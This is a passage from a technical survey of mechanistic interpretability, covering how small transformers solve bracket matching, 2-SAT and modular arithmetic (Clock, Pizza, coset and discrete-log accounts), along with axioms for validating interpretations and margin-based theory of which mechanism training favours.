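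More generally, Redwood Research notes that causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. It also can't distinguish a quantity from another that determines it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network part that holds 1/x but is hypothesized to hold x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so every permitted replacement leaves the answer unchanged and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

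One member of the Redwood team later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret these scores, and that the negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Even so, the classifier is one of the clearer examples of a network that divides its task into the same conjuncts as the specification. Different heads deliver the two tests to the output, but both tests rely on the proportions from head 0.0, so damage to that head should harm both.

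### Several bracket types and no visible stack

A running count is enough to check whether brackets balance only when there is a single type. With two types, `[()]` is balanced and `([)]` is not, although each has one pair of each type. The textbook method therefore keeps a stack of unclosed brackets and checks that each closing bracket matches the latest entry, which it then removes. If a transformer used attention to look up the top of this stack, one head would attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

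The transformers that Wen and colleagues trained, mentioned in the first section, mostly lacked this attention pattern. They had two layers with one head each and learned to predict the next closing bracket in strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. To measure how much the mechanism varied, the researchers trained each design from 40 random starting points and computed the sum of squared differences between pairs of second-layer attention patterns on one string. The average was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24.

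A proof in the same paper, about two-layer networks with a fixed first layer of this kind, shows why attention can vary so much. Inserting a matched pair such as `()` into a string, however many times, doesn't change the correct prediction, because the pair is already closed. If each pair left a remainder in the sum that the second layer computes, enough pairs would outweigh the bracket that still needs closing. A network that is right at every length must therefore make the contributions of the two brackets in a pair cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition.

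The condition is compatible with many attention patterns, including a uniform one. If the two brackets of a pair contribute opposite vectors, they cancel under uniform attention and only the unclosed brackets remain in the sum. The MLP can then identify the type of the deepest unclosed bracket. Networks that the researchers forced to attend uniformly exceeded 99% accuracy. If each unclosed bracket still carries its type and depth, the sum contains the same information as a stack, although no stack is visible in the attention pattern. In the bracket classifier, head 0.0 also attends almost uniformly over later positions, and the team understood the head only by studying its output. A later section covers extracting a complete program for nested brackets, which goes further than inspecting attention.

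The trained networks had not fully learned the rule, however. Matched brackets still influenced their predictions, which the grammar rules out, but this was not apparent from their high accuracy on short strings. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, their accuracy was much lower, and networks that violated the balance condition more were less accurate. Wen and colleagues then penalized the networks during training whenever a nested group of matched brackets at the start of a string changed later predictions. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

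### A network that decides satisfiability

The second transformer takes a logical formula as its input. The formula is a CNF with two *literals* in each clause, where a literal is a variable or its negation. It is *satisfiable* if at least one assignment of truth values to the variables makes every clause true. For instance,

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

is satisfiable, because it holds when x₁ is true. By contrast, a formula that contains all four clauses one can build from x₀, x₁ and their negations, with one literal from each variable, is unsatisfiable, since each assignment violates one of them. Deciding whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment is the 2-SAT problem.

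Palumbo and colleagues generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and used 60% of them for training. Their transformer has two blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP. It classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

The first block works as a parser. Each clause in the input has four tokens: an opening bracket, two literals and a closing bracket. At the position of a clause's second literal, the attention head attends mostly to that literal and the one before it, which collects the whole clause at that position. Palumbo and colleagues computed the worst case over all possible formulas and found that most of the attention always stays within the clause, except in the first clause, where some goes to the uninformative opening bracket. The second block then attends mainly to the ten positions that hold the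 clauses.

Attention in the second block does not show what the network does next, so the researchers examined the block's MLP. Only 34 of its 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push towards "satisfiable". Without them, the network would always answer "unsatisfiable". The neurons test the formula against the 32 possible assignments of its five variables, and how strongly each neuron responds depends on which assignments satisfy the formula. We can write an assignment as five letters, so that TFFFF means that x₀ is true and the other four variables are false.

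A single neuron can test whether an assignment satisfies a formula. It starts with a positive value, and each clause in the formula that the assignment makes false subtracts a large amount. For TFFFF, such clauses include "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₀ or x₃", and the neuron is active only if the formula contains none of them. Palumbo and colleagues show that the second block can compute this, but the trained neurons don't do so exactly. For every neuron and every assignment that usually activates it, they found a formula that the assignment satisfies but that doesn't activate the neuron enough.

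The last step resembles an "or", because a single neuron with an activity slightly above 2 is enough to produce a "satisfiable" answer. Each of the 34 neurons has an output weight above 2.9, and the rest of the network pushes towards "unsatisfiable" by less than 6. In practice, several moderately active neurons often produce the answer together.

### Two readings of the same neurons

Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists one or more assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. It lists one assignment for 19 neurons and two or three for the other 15. The second description uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that reduce a neuron's activity. For example, one neuron is active if TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not.

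When a neuron's list has several assignments, one is central and each of the others differs from it in a single variable. Neuron 10's list, for instance, has TFFFF, TFTFF and TTFFF, while its decision tree contains only TFFFF. A formula that one assignment satisfies often remains true when one variable changes. The researchers built the lists from average activity, so some entries may be there only because of this correlation.

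On the other hand, the lists cover all 32 assignments, while the decision trees miss two, because TFTFF and TTTFT activate no tree. If a formula's only satisfying assignment is one of these two, the decision trees give the wrong answer. In the simpler reading, three neurons respond to each of these assignments, which fits the observation that several moderately active neurons can together determine the answer.

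### Four axioms for an interpretation

To compare such readings, Palumbo and colleagues propose four conditions that a valid interpretation should satisfy. They treat the network as a series of steps n₁, n₂ and n₃, and the interpretation as a program with matching steps h₁, h₂ and h₃. In the 2-SAT network these steps are parsing the clauses, testing the assignments, and combining the results with "or". A function α translates the network's internal values into the program's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into internal values. For the second step and an input x, the axioms are:

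- *prefix equivalence*: α(n₂(n₁(x))) = h₂(h₁(x))
- *component equivalence*: α(n₂(n₁(x))) = h₂(α(n₁(x)))
- *prefix replaceability*: n₃(γ(h₂(h₁(x)))) = n₃(n₂(n₁(x)))
- *component replaceability*: n₃(γ(h₂(α(n₁(x))))) = n₃(n₂(n₁(x)))

The equivalence axioms compare intermediate results, and the replaceability axioms compare final answers after program steps have replaced network steps. "Prefix" means that the program runs from the start, so its errors can build up, while "component" means that only one step comes from the program.

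Each equation may fail on a small share of inputs, ε. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a confidence interval for this share, so an equation that holds on all 80,000 of their test formulas still has a reported ε of 0.0000374.

| Axiom | Parsing | Testing, decision trees | Testing, lists | Final "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 0.0128 (trees), 0.00290 (lists) |
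| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.309 | 0.00433 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00290 | 0.0128 (trees), 0.00290 (lists) |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00290 | 0.00433 |

The parser passes easily if the test ignores the order of the two literals in a clause, but the error rises to 0.849 if order counts. The network does not reliably keep the order, which has no effect on whether a formula is satisfiable. Replacing the first block with the program's parser still changes 4.2% of the answers, partly because the replacement ignores any information a clause position receives from earlier clauses.

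The two kinds of axiom favour different readings of the neurons. The decision trees predict the neurons better. At least one of the 34 predictions is wrong for about 18% of formulas with the trees and about 31% with the lists. But the lists predict the network's final answer better, with an error of 0.3% compared with 1.3% for the trees.

The lists give a good result because they cover every assignment, which makes "or" over the lists true exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The program is therefore a correct 2-SAT solver for five variables, and it disagrees with the network only where the network is wrong, which happens on 0.24% of the original test formulas. Any other correct solver would agree with the network equally often, so the evidence that the network tests assignments has to come from its neurons.

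The program also has to be adjusted to match the network. The researchers count a neuron as active above 0.5, but when they insert the program's result into the network, they set each active neuron to 2. If they insert 0.5 instead, the share of changed answers rises to 24.9% for the trees and 13.5% for the lists. So the last step is a weighted sum, which "or" approximates.

To show why testing each step separately is not enough, Palumbo and colleagues made the program's parser replace 1% of clauses with random ones. Both component axioms gave the same results as before for the later steps, but the prefix errors rose from 0.182 to 0.212 for the decision trees and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 for the final answer. Small errors in each step of a deep network could add up in the same way.

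They also re-tested a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines, the subject of the next section. Earlier work had examined the explanation's steps separately but had not run it from the start. With the new axioms, the explanation matched on every test input, for an ε of 0.000335. This result depends on what counts as a match, since the intermediate values are continuous. For the middle step, the researchers treated two values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the program's values differed from the network's on almost every input, and ε was 1. The explanation therefore describes what the later steps use but doesn't reproduce the network's exact internal values.

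### Following the definition by brute force

The parser in the 2-SAT network matches the structure of the written formula, with one position for each clause. The rest of the network follows the definition of satisfiability almost literally. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. The neurons test the assignments, and the final step checks whether any test succeeded. If this definition is the specification and each assignment is a case, the network is divided in approximately the same way as the specification, though some neurons serve several cases.

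A programmer would probably specify a search through implications instead. The clause "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, and if y is false, x must be true. The search follows these implications from literal to literal. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, assuming it is true implies that it is false, and assuming it is false implies that it is true. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the length of the formula, whereas the number of assignments doubles with every new variable. Relative to this specification, the network has an alternative decomposition, because it contains a truth table instead of a search.

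The truth table could fit in the network because the training formulas never had more than five variables. With one neuron per assignment, the 512 neurons in the second block would be enough for nine variables but not for ten. Nothing in the training data favoured a method that works for formulas of any size, and the network's accuracy on five variables is no evidence that it has one.

The bracket classifier is closer to what a programmer would write, because it computes a quantity once and uses it in two tests. But its equal-count heads also check the first bracket and respond to some depth failures, so finding a head that carries one conjunct doesn't show that the head implements only that conjunct.

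## Modular arithmetic: a readable method that nobody specified

The 2-SAT network follows the definition of its task by brute force. Networks that learn modular addition also use a method people can understand, but that method is not part of the task's usual definition.

In addition modulo p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and a sum that reaches p starts again from 0. A programmer would specify this with two cases:

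- if a + b is below p, return a + b;
- otherwise, return a + b − p.

With p = 7, the sum 1 + 1 falls under the first case and 3 + 6 under the second. Both give 2.

The training data don't mark this division. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the paper that started this line of work, gave every number an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 6 is larger than 3. The network is trained on part of an addition table and has to fill in the rest. Such a table doesn't even determine which sums wrap round. If we rename every number x as 3x modulo 7, the sum 3 + 6 = 2, which wraps round, becomes 2 + 4 = 6, which doesn't. The renamed table is still a correct addition table, and nothing in the data favours either set of names.

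### Grokking

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on a random part of each table and tested them on the rest. When they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97, accuracy on the training pairs was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on new pairs barely moved until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. The researchers called this late change from memorising the examples to solving new ones *grokking*. On one task, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training.

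Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons. So a late jump in accuracy is not evidence for any particular mechanism.

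### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. In idealised form, its method has four steps:

1. The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the *frequency*, which is how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p − 1.
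2. The attention layer and the MLP combine the two inputs with the standard identities
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The final weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

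Take p = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, and 102.9° is the position of 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
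| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The sum 1 + 1 produces the same table. A cosine has the same value after a full turn, so the method has no separate wrap-around case and never compares a + b with 7 or subtracts 7.

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more for larger moduli. With p = 113 and frequency 1 alone, the right answer would beat its neighbours by only 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each is a renaming like the one above, because frequency k puts the number a where frequency 1 would put ka. What counts as a full turn therefore differs between frequencies.

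This is an alternative decomposition into frequencies, each of which computes a blurred version of the whole answer for every input. In the idealised method, removing a frequency impairs the answers to 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 equally, so sorting the errors by the specification's two cases would show no difference between them.

Wrap-around can still matter for training. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add long lists of numbers, and attribute the task's difficulty to how often the total passes the modulus. For some training examples, they asked for the answer under a modulus several times larger, which the total passes less often. With 64 numbers and a modulus of 974,269, 97.0% of the answers were within a 5% tolerance after training on 100,000 examples, compared with 9.5% for an earlier method that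 filled many of the training lists with zeros. The experiments measured accuracy and did not examine the mechanism.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns. Only six frequencies had noticeable strength in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them, the key frequencies. The weights from the MLP's neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variation, and the neuron's output weights contained only that frequency. The frequencies are therefore also physically separate parts of the network, with most neurons belonging to one of them.

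The ablations agree with this reading:

- Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
- Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Keeping only the key frequencies *lowered* the loss by 70%.
- Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27. A uniform guess among 113 answers has a loss of 4.73.

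Improved performance after ablation is a stronger result than preserved performance, because it suggests that the rest of the network contributes noise. But the logit ablations test only the form of the output and provide little evidence about how the MLP obtains the products in step 2. The re-test by Palumbo and colleagues similarly left the exact internal values uncertain.

Nanda and colleagues used the same ablations to study how the method emerges, tracking two quantities through training. *Restricted loss* is the loss with only the final network's key frequencies kept in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples with only those frequencies removed.

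| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, with or without the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but test loss stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly drops |

During circuit formation, the network has two mechanisms for the same training examples, a memorised table and a growing set of rotations. Testing it on new pairs would not reveal the second mechanism or its progress. Both measures require knowing which frequencies the network will end up with, so researchers can compute them only after training. Without weight decay or other regularisation, these networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together.

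In a later self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post that preceded the paper, Nanda wrote that people often overrate the result and that using a small model on a clean algorithmic task had made interpretation unusually easy. But the method also appears in a rather different kind of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to add modulo 23, with pictures of the letters A to W as the numbers. The model grokked, its attention layer encoded the letters at four frequencies, and the products from the trigonometric identities appeared at the input to its MLP.

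### The Pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method described above the *Clock* and found a second, which they called the *Pizza*. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some they replaced learned attention with uniform attention, which can only average the two inputs, not multiply them. A network with uniform attention still reached perfect accuracy, using the Pizza method.

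The method starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 51.4°, and the one for 3 + 6 lies at 231.4°, on the same line but across the centre. For numbers less than half a circle apart, the midpoint's side of the centre depends on whether the sum has wrapped round, so at this stage the two halves of the line match the two cases of the specification.

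The next step erases them. The network has to double the angle to get from (a + b)/2 to a + b, and it can do so with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Moving to the opposite side of the centre changes the sign of both coordinates, and absolute values ignore signs. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The final score for an answer c is

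|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, so a Pizza network gives the correct answer a lower score for some sums than for others with the same answer. At frequency 1 this factor is 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle. At frequency 2 the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90, so a second circle makes up for the low factor on the first. Zhong and colleagues saw this when they cut down the embedding of a trained Pizza network. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle left and 91.4% with three.

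Zhong and colleagues also compared the two formulas with the network's logits when it had only one circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%. This is good evidence for the form of the output. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for every input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but that this does not explain how it does so. Yip and colleagues describe the doubling as a form of numerical integration.

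Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one method to the other by blending learned and uniform attention. Networks tended towards the Clock rather than the Pizza as the share of learned attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share to produce a Clock. They suggest that extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks fell in between and may have used the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others.

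These results apply to only some of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In other networks the embeddings lay on lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that they are not. In hundreds of trained networks they looked at the input to each first-layer neuron, before the ReLU. With either kind of attention, it was close to

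cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

for some shift φ. This is a plain sum of a term in a and a term in b, and it depends only on the midpoint. The published example networks of Zhong and colleagues, one Clock and one Pizza, both showed this pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

That conclusion may be too strong. They trained on 90% of the pairs with p = 59, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% with p = 113. The two groups also measured different things. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons after the ReLU, and a ReLU applied to a sum of two cosines produces the products that the Clock needs, so both sets of measurements can be right. The outputs of Pizza and Clock networks also differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit depended on the distance between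 a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean less dependence. Their Pizza example scored 0.17 and their Clock example 0.85.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

Addition modulo p is the simplest example of a *group*, a set whose elements combine by a fixed rule and can be undone. The permutations of five objects form a larger group with 120 elements, in which the order of the two inputs matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one method for all finite groups. It relies on *representations*, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. The network would

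1. turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b),
2. multiply them to get ρ(ab), and
3. score each answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is highest when c = ab.

For addition, the matrices are rotations and the score in step 3 is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). The Clock is a special case in which each frequency corresponds to one representation.

Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in a network trained on permutations. One records only whether a permutation is even or odd, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and discarding the rest reduced the loss by 70%. Other runs learned different representations, and the number and order also varied. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence that networks share a general principle but differ in the representations they learn.

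The rival account uses *cosets*. In addition modulo 6, the set {0, 3} is closed under addition, and shifting it gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Among permutations of five objects, the 24 that send the first object to the third place form a coset. Power and colleagues found a hint of cosets in 2022, when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on permutations and saw that the clusters were cosets. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) then reverse-engineered networks trained under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues. It found circuits built on cosets and refuted the claim that matrix multiplication is the universal method, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026)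 uses Stander, Yu and colleagues' set-up for the same group and for related tasks.

A coset circuit could work by tracking one object at a time. If b sends the first object to the third place, and a sends whatever is in the third place to the fifth, then the combined permutation sends the first object to the fifth place. That leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers, and similar tests on other objects narrow them down to one. A programmer would specify the composition of permutations in much the same way, so a network that used these cosets would divide the task almost as that specification does. Other cosets, such as those in the plot by Power and colleagues, do not correspond to single objects.

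The two accounts are harder to tell apart than the dispute suggests. For the four-by-four matrices, the score in step 3 equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A circuit that tested each object separately and counted the agreements would produce the same scores, up to a constant. The entries of ρ(ab) are also weighted sums of such tests, so finding the matrix in the hidden layer doesn't show which account is right. Checking whether each individual neuron responds to membership of a coset can.

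### One template for all of them?

McCracken and colleagues treat all these mechanisms as versions of an approximate *Chinese Remainder Theorem*. The theorem covers a modulus that is a product of numbers without common factors, such as 6 = 2 × 3. To add 5 and 4 modulo 6, one can add them modulo 2, which gives 1, and modulo 3, which gives 0. The first result places the answer in the coset {1, 3, 5} and the second places it in the coset {0, 3}, so it must be 3. A neuron with frequency 2 can detect cosets like {0, 3}, because cos(2π · 2x/6) is the same for x and x + 3.

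The same happens with a larger modulus such as n = 66. A neuron of frequency 11 repeats its response every six numbers, so it divides the 66 numbers into six cosets of eleven. If it responds most strongly to 0, 6, 12 and so on, it responds half as strongly to the numbers next to those and not at all to the rest.

Because 67 is prime, no frequency repeats exactly when n = 67, but frequency 6 comes close. Adding 11 to a number changes its angle by 66/67 of a turn, so 0, 11 and 22 get almost the same value. McCracken and colleagues call a run of evenly spaced numbers like this an *approximate coset*. Each frequency gives high scores to the approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the number they share gets the highest total. The moduli 59 and 113 are also prime, so every Clock and Pizza described above would use approximate cosets.

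This unification may reflect how closely we look at the networks rather than a finding about them, and part of it follows from the definition of an approximate coset. A run of any length counts as one, and a cosine is positive on about half of its circle. Any neuron whose input is a single wave must therefore be active on an approximate coset, whatever the rest of the network does with the result.

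McCracken and colleagues found that the inputs to first-layer neurons are waves across MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the MLPs, they could replace the neurons of every layer with fitted waves and still get 100% test accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also needed terms in a + b. The inputs could easily have taken another form. If a network followed the two-case specification, its neurons would have inputs that rise steadily with a + b and cross a threshold at p, and a single wave would fit those badly. It would also fit a memorised table badly. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as in the exact theorem. The next section covers theorems about that number.

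The link to the theorem is looser. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact version, which needs a set of cosets that together determine the answer. With n = 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these alongside several that do not, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. The researchers then widened the hypothesis to cover these results. They extended it to permutations using work by Stander and colleagues, and they conjecture, but have not tested, that it holds for other groups.

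The shared template is enough to show that the wrap-around case is missing, since none of its versions has a branch for it. But it leaves out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is needed to predict which sums a network will answer with the least confidence.

### Multiplication as addition under other names

Modular multiplication shows how much the findings can depend on how researchers search. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to multiply modulo 97 and looked for key frequencies. They found that the networks used all frequencies about equally, which suggested a mechanism quite unlike the Clock.

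Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found a Clock by reordering the numbers. Modulo a prime, the powers of a suitable number run through all the numbers except zero. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat. The exponent that produces a number is its *discrete logarithm*, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. The exponents add up to 7, which is 1 modulo 6, so the product is 3¹ = 3. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves 3 when divided by 7.

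Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, using the same settings as Nanda and colleagues. None of its 512 neurons had a dominant frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 did when the numbers were ordered by their discrete logarithms. In that order, the embedding had four key frequencies. One of these, frequency 56, separates the numbers that are squares modulo 113 from those that are not.

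Power and colleagues gave a reason to expect this in 2022. Because the network sees only arbitrary symbols, multiplication without zero is the same task as addition with a modulus one smaller. Furuta and colleagues froze the attention and MLP weights of a network that had learned multiplication and trained only a new embedding and new output weights for addition. This sped up learning, as did transferring weights from addition to multiplication. Reusing the embedding from one task hindered learning the other. Both results are what one would expect if the two tasks use the same computation but arrange the numbers differently.

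Nguyen's evidence consists of frequency patterns, with no ablations. About 80% of the random starting points led to this mechanism, and the paper does not describe what the rest led to. The experiment also left out zero, the one input that might have forced a case split. Zero has no discrete logarithm, so a network that multiplies all the numbers would need another way to handle it.

Polynomials are less well understood. Furuta and colleagues found that networks easily learned (a + b)² and (a + b)³ from 30% of the table, but needed 80% for a² + ab + b². They link success to whether the expression factors into sums or differences of a and b. For expressions that do, the weights showed a mixture of the patterns for addition and multiplication, but they could derive exact methods in only a few cases. They searched with the numbers in their usual order, so they may have missed structure in these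 tasks too. Modulo 97, a² + ab + b² does factor, as (a − 35b)(a − 61b), but the networks apparently could not learn to use this from a small share of the table. For x³ + xy² + y, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation even with 95% of the table. Those networks had in effect memorised their examples, so there is no compact decomposition to find.

### A task with an explicit case split

In modular addition the two cases turned out to be avoidable. Power and colleagues also trained a network on a rule, modulo 97, whose cases look harder to merge:

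- if y is odd, return x/y;
- if y is even, return x − y.

The network generalised to new pairs. Power and colleagues remark that it has to treat x as a number to subtract from in one case and as a number to divide in the other, and that generalisation is evidently possible even for rules that do not reduce to a single simple operation. They report only the network's accuracy, and there is no known account of its mechanism. Furuta and colleagues left modular division out of their analysis because it has to be split into cases.

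A Clock for subtraction needs the numbers in their usual order, and a Clock for division needs them in the order of their discrete logarithms. Related results suggest that a network that divides the task as the specification does would store x in both orders and use y to choose between them. The symbols do not show which numbers are odd, but the embedding could record this for each of the 97 values of y. Furuta and colleagues found both kinds of pattern in one embedding when they trained a network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. But their input included a separate symbol for the operation, and they did not ablate one pattern to test whether only the corresponding operation got worse.

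A network could conceivably do this task without the split, because both cases multiply x by one number and add another. Division by y multiplies x by 1/y and adds 0, while subtraction multiplies x by 1 and adds −y. A network that had learned to apply any rule of this form could treat all values of y alike, as rotation treats all sums alike. Removing the frequencies in the discrete logarithm of x would help show which mechanism a network uses. If it handles the cases separately, the removal should ruin its answers for odd y and leave those for even y intact.

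## Proofs about which decomposition training favours

Researchers found the clause codes and the Clock by inspecting networks after training. They have also tried to prove which mechanism training will favour among the many that fit the examples. The proofs cover only small, simplified networks. They include results on a logical formula, where the favoured mechanism follows the specification, and on modular addition, where it doesn't.

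### Norm, margin and KKT points

The *norm* of a network is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Its *margin* on a training example is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one. In a yes-or-no task with a single logit, the margin is that logit, with its sign reversed if the correct answer is "no". The margin on a data set is the smallest margin on any example, so it is positive only if the network answers every example correctly.

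A network can raise its margin without changing any answer. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies every logit by four. Theorists call a network *homogeneous* if scaling its weights multiplies its outputs by a fixed power of the scale. To compare such networks, they scale each one to a weight norm of 1 before measuring its margin. Suppose two ReLU networks of the kind above have margins of 0.1 and 0.4 at that norm. To reach a margin of 1, the first needs a norm of 3.16 and the second only 1.58. Looking for the largest margin at a fixed norm is therefore the same as looking for the smallest norm with a margin of at least 1.

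Gradient descent tends towards such networks even without weight decay. Once every answer is right, an example with margin z has a loss of about e^(−z). Two examples with margins of 2 and 5 have losses of about 0.135 and 0.007, so the first accounts for 95% of the total, and training mostly raises the smallest margin. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trace the theory to a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues for linear models. Later proofs by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky cover homogeneous networks. The weights keep growing, but their proportions converge to those of a *KKT point* (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of the smallest-norm problem.

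For a network with weights θ and a single logit f, and with yᵢ = 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", a KKT point has a margin of at least 1 on every example and satisfies

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 if the margin on example i is above 1.

Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the logit for example i changes with each weight. Roughly, at a KKT point no small change to the weights can lower the norm without pushing some margin below 1. A KKT point is *globally optimal* if it also has the smallest norm of all weights that keep every margin at least 1, but not every KKT point does.

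### Formulas in which no variable repeats

In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) applied this theory to DNFs in which each variable appears once and all inputs are equally likely. They used a convex network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and fixed output weights, so hidden neurons can only move the output towards "yes". In their experiments, training produced compact networks whose neurons aligned with the clauses, although many other networks also fit the data perfectly.

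They then proved that a network that memorises the training examples is not a KKT point, so gradient descent with infinitely small steps cannot converge to it. They also proved that the globally optimal KKT points are exactly the networks aligned with the clauses.

A small example shows why. Take the formula

(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)

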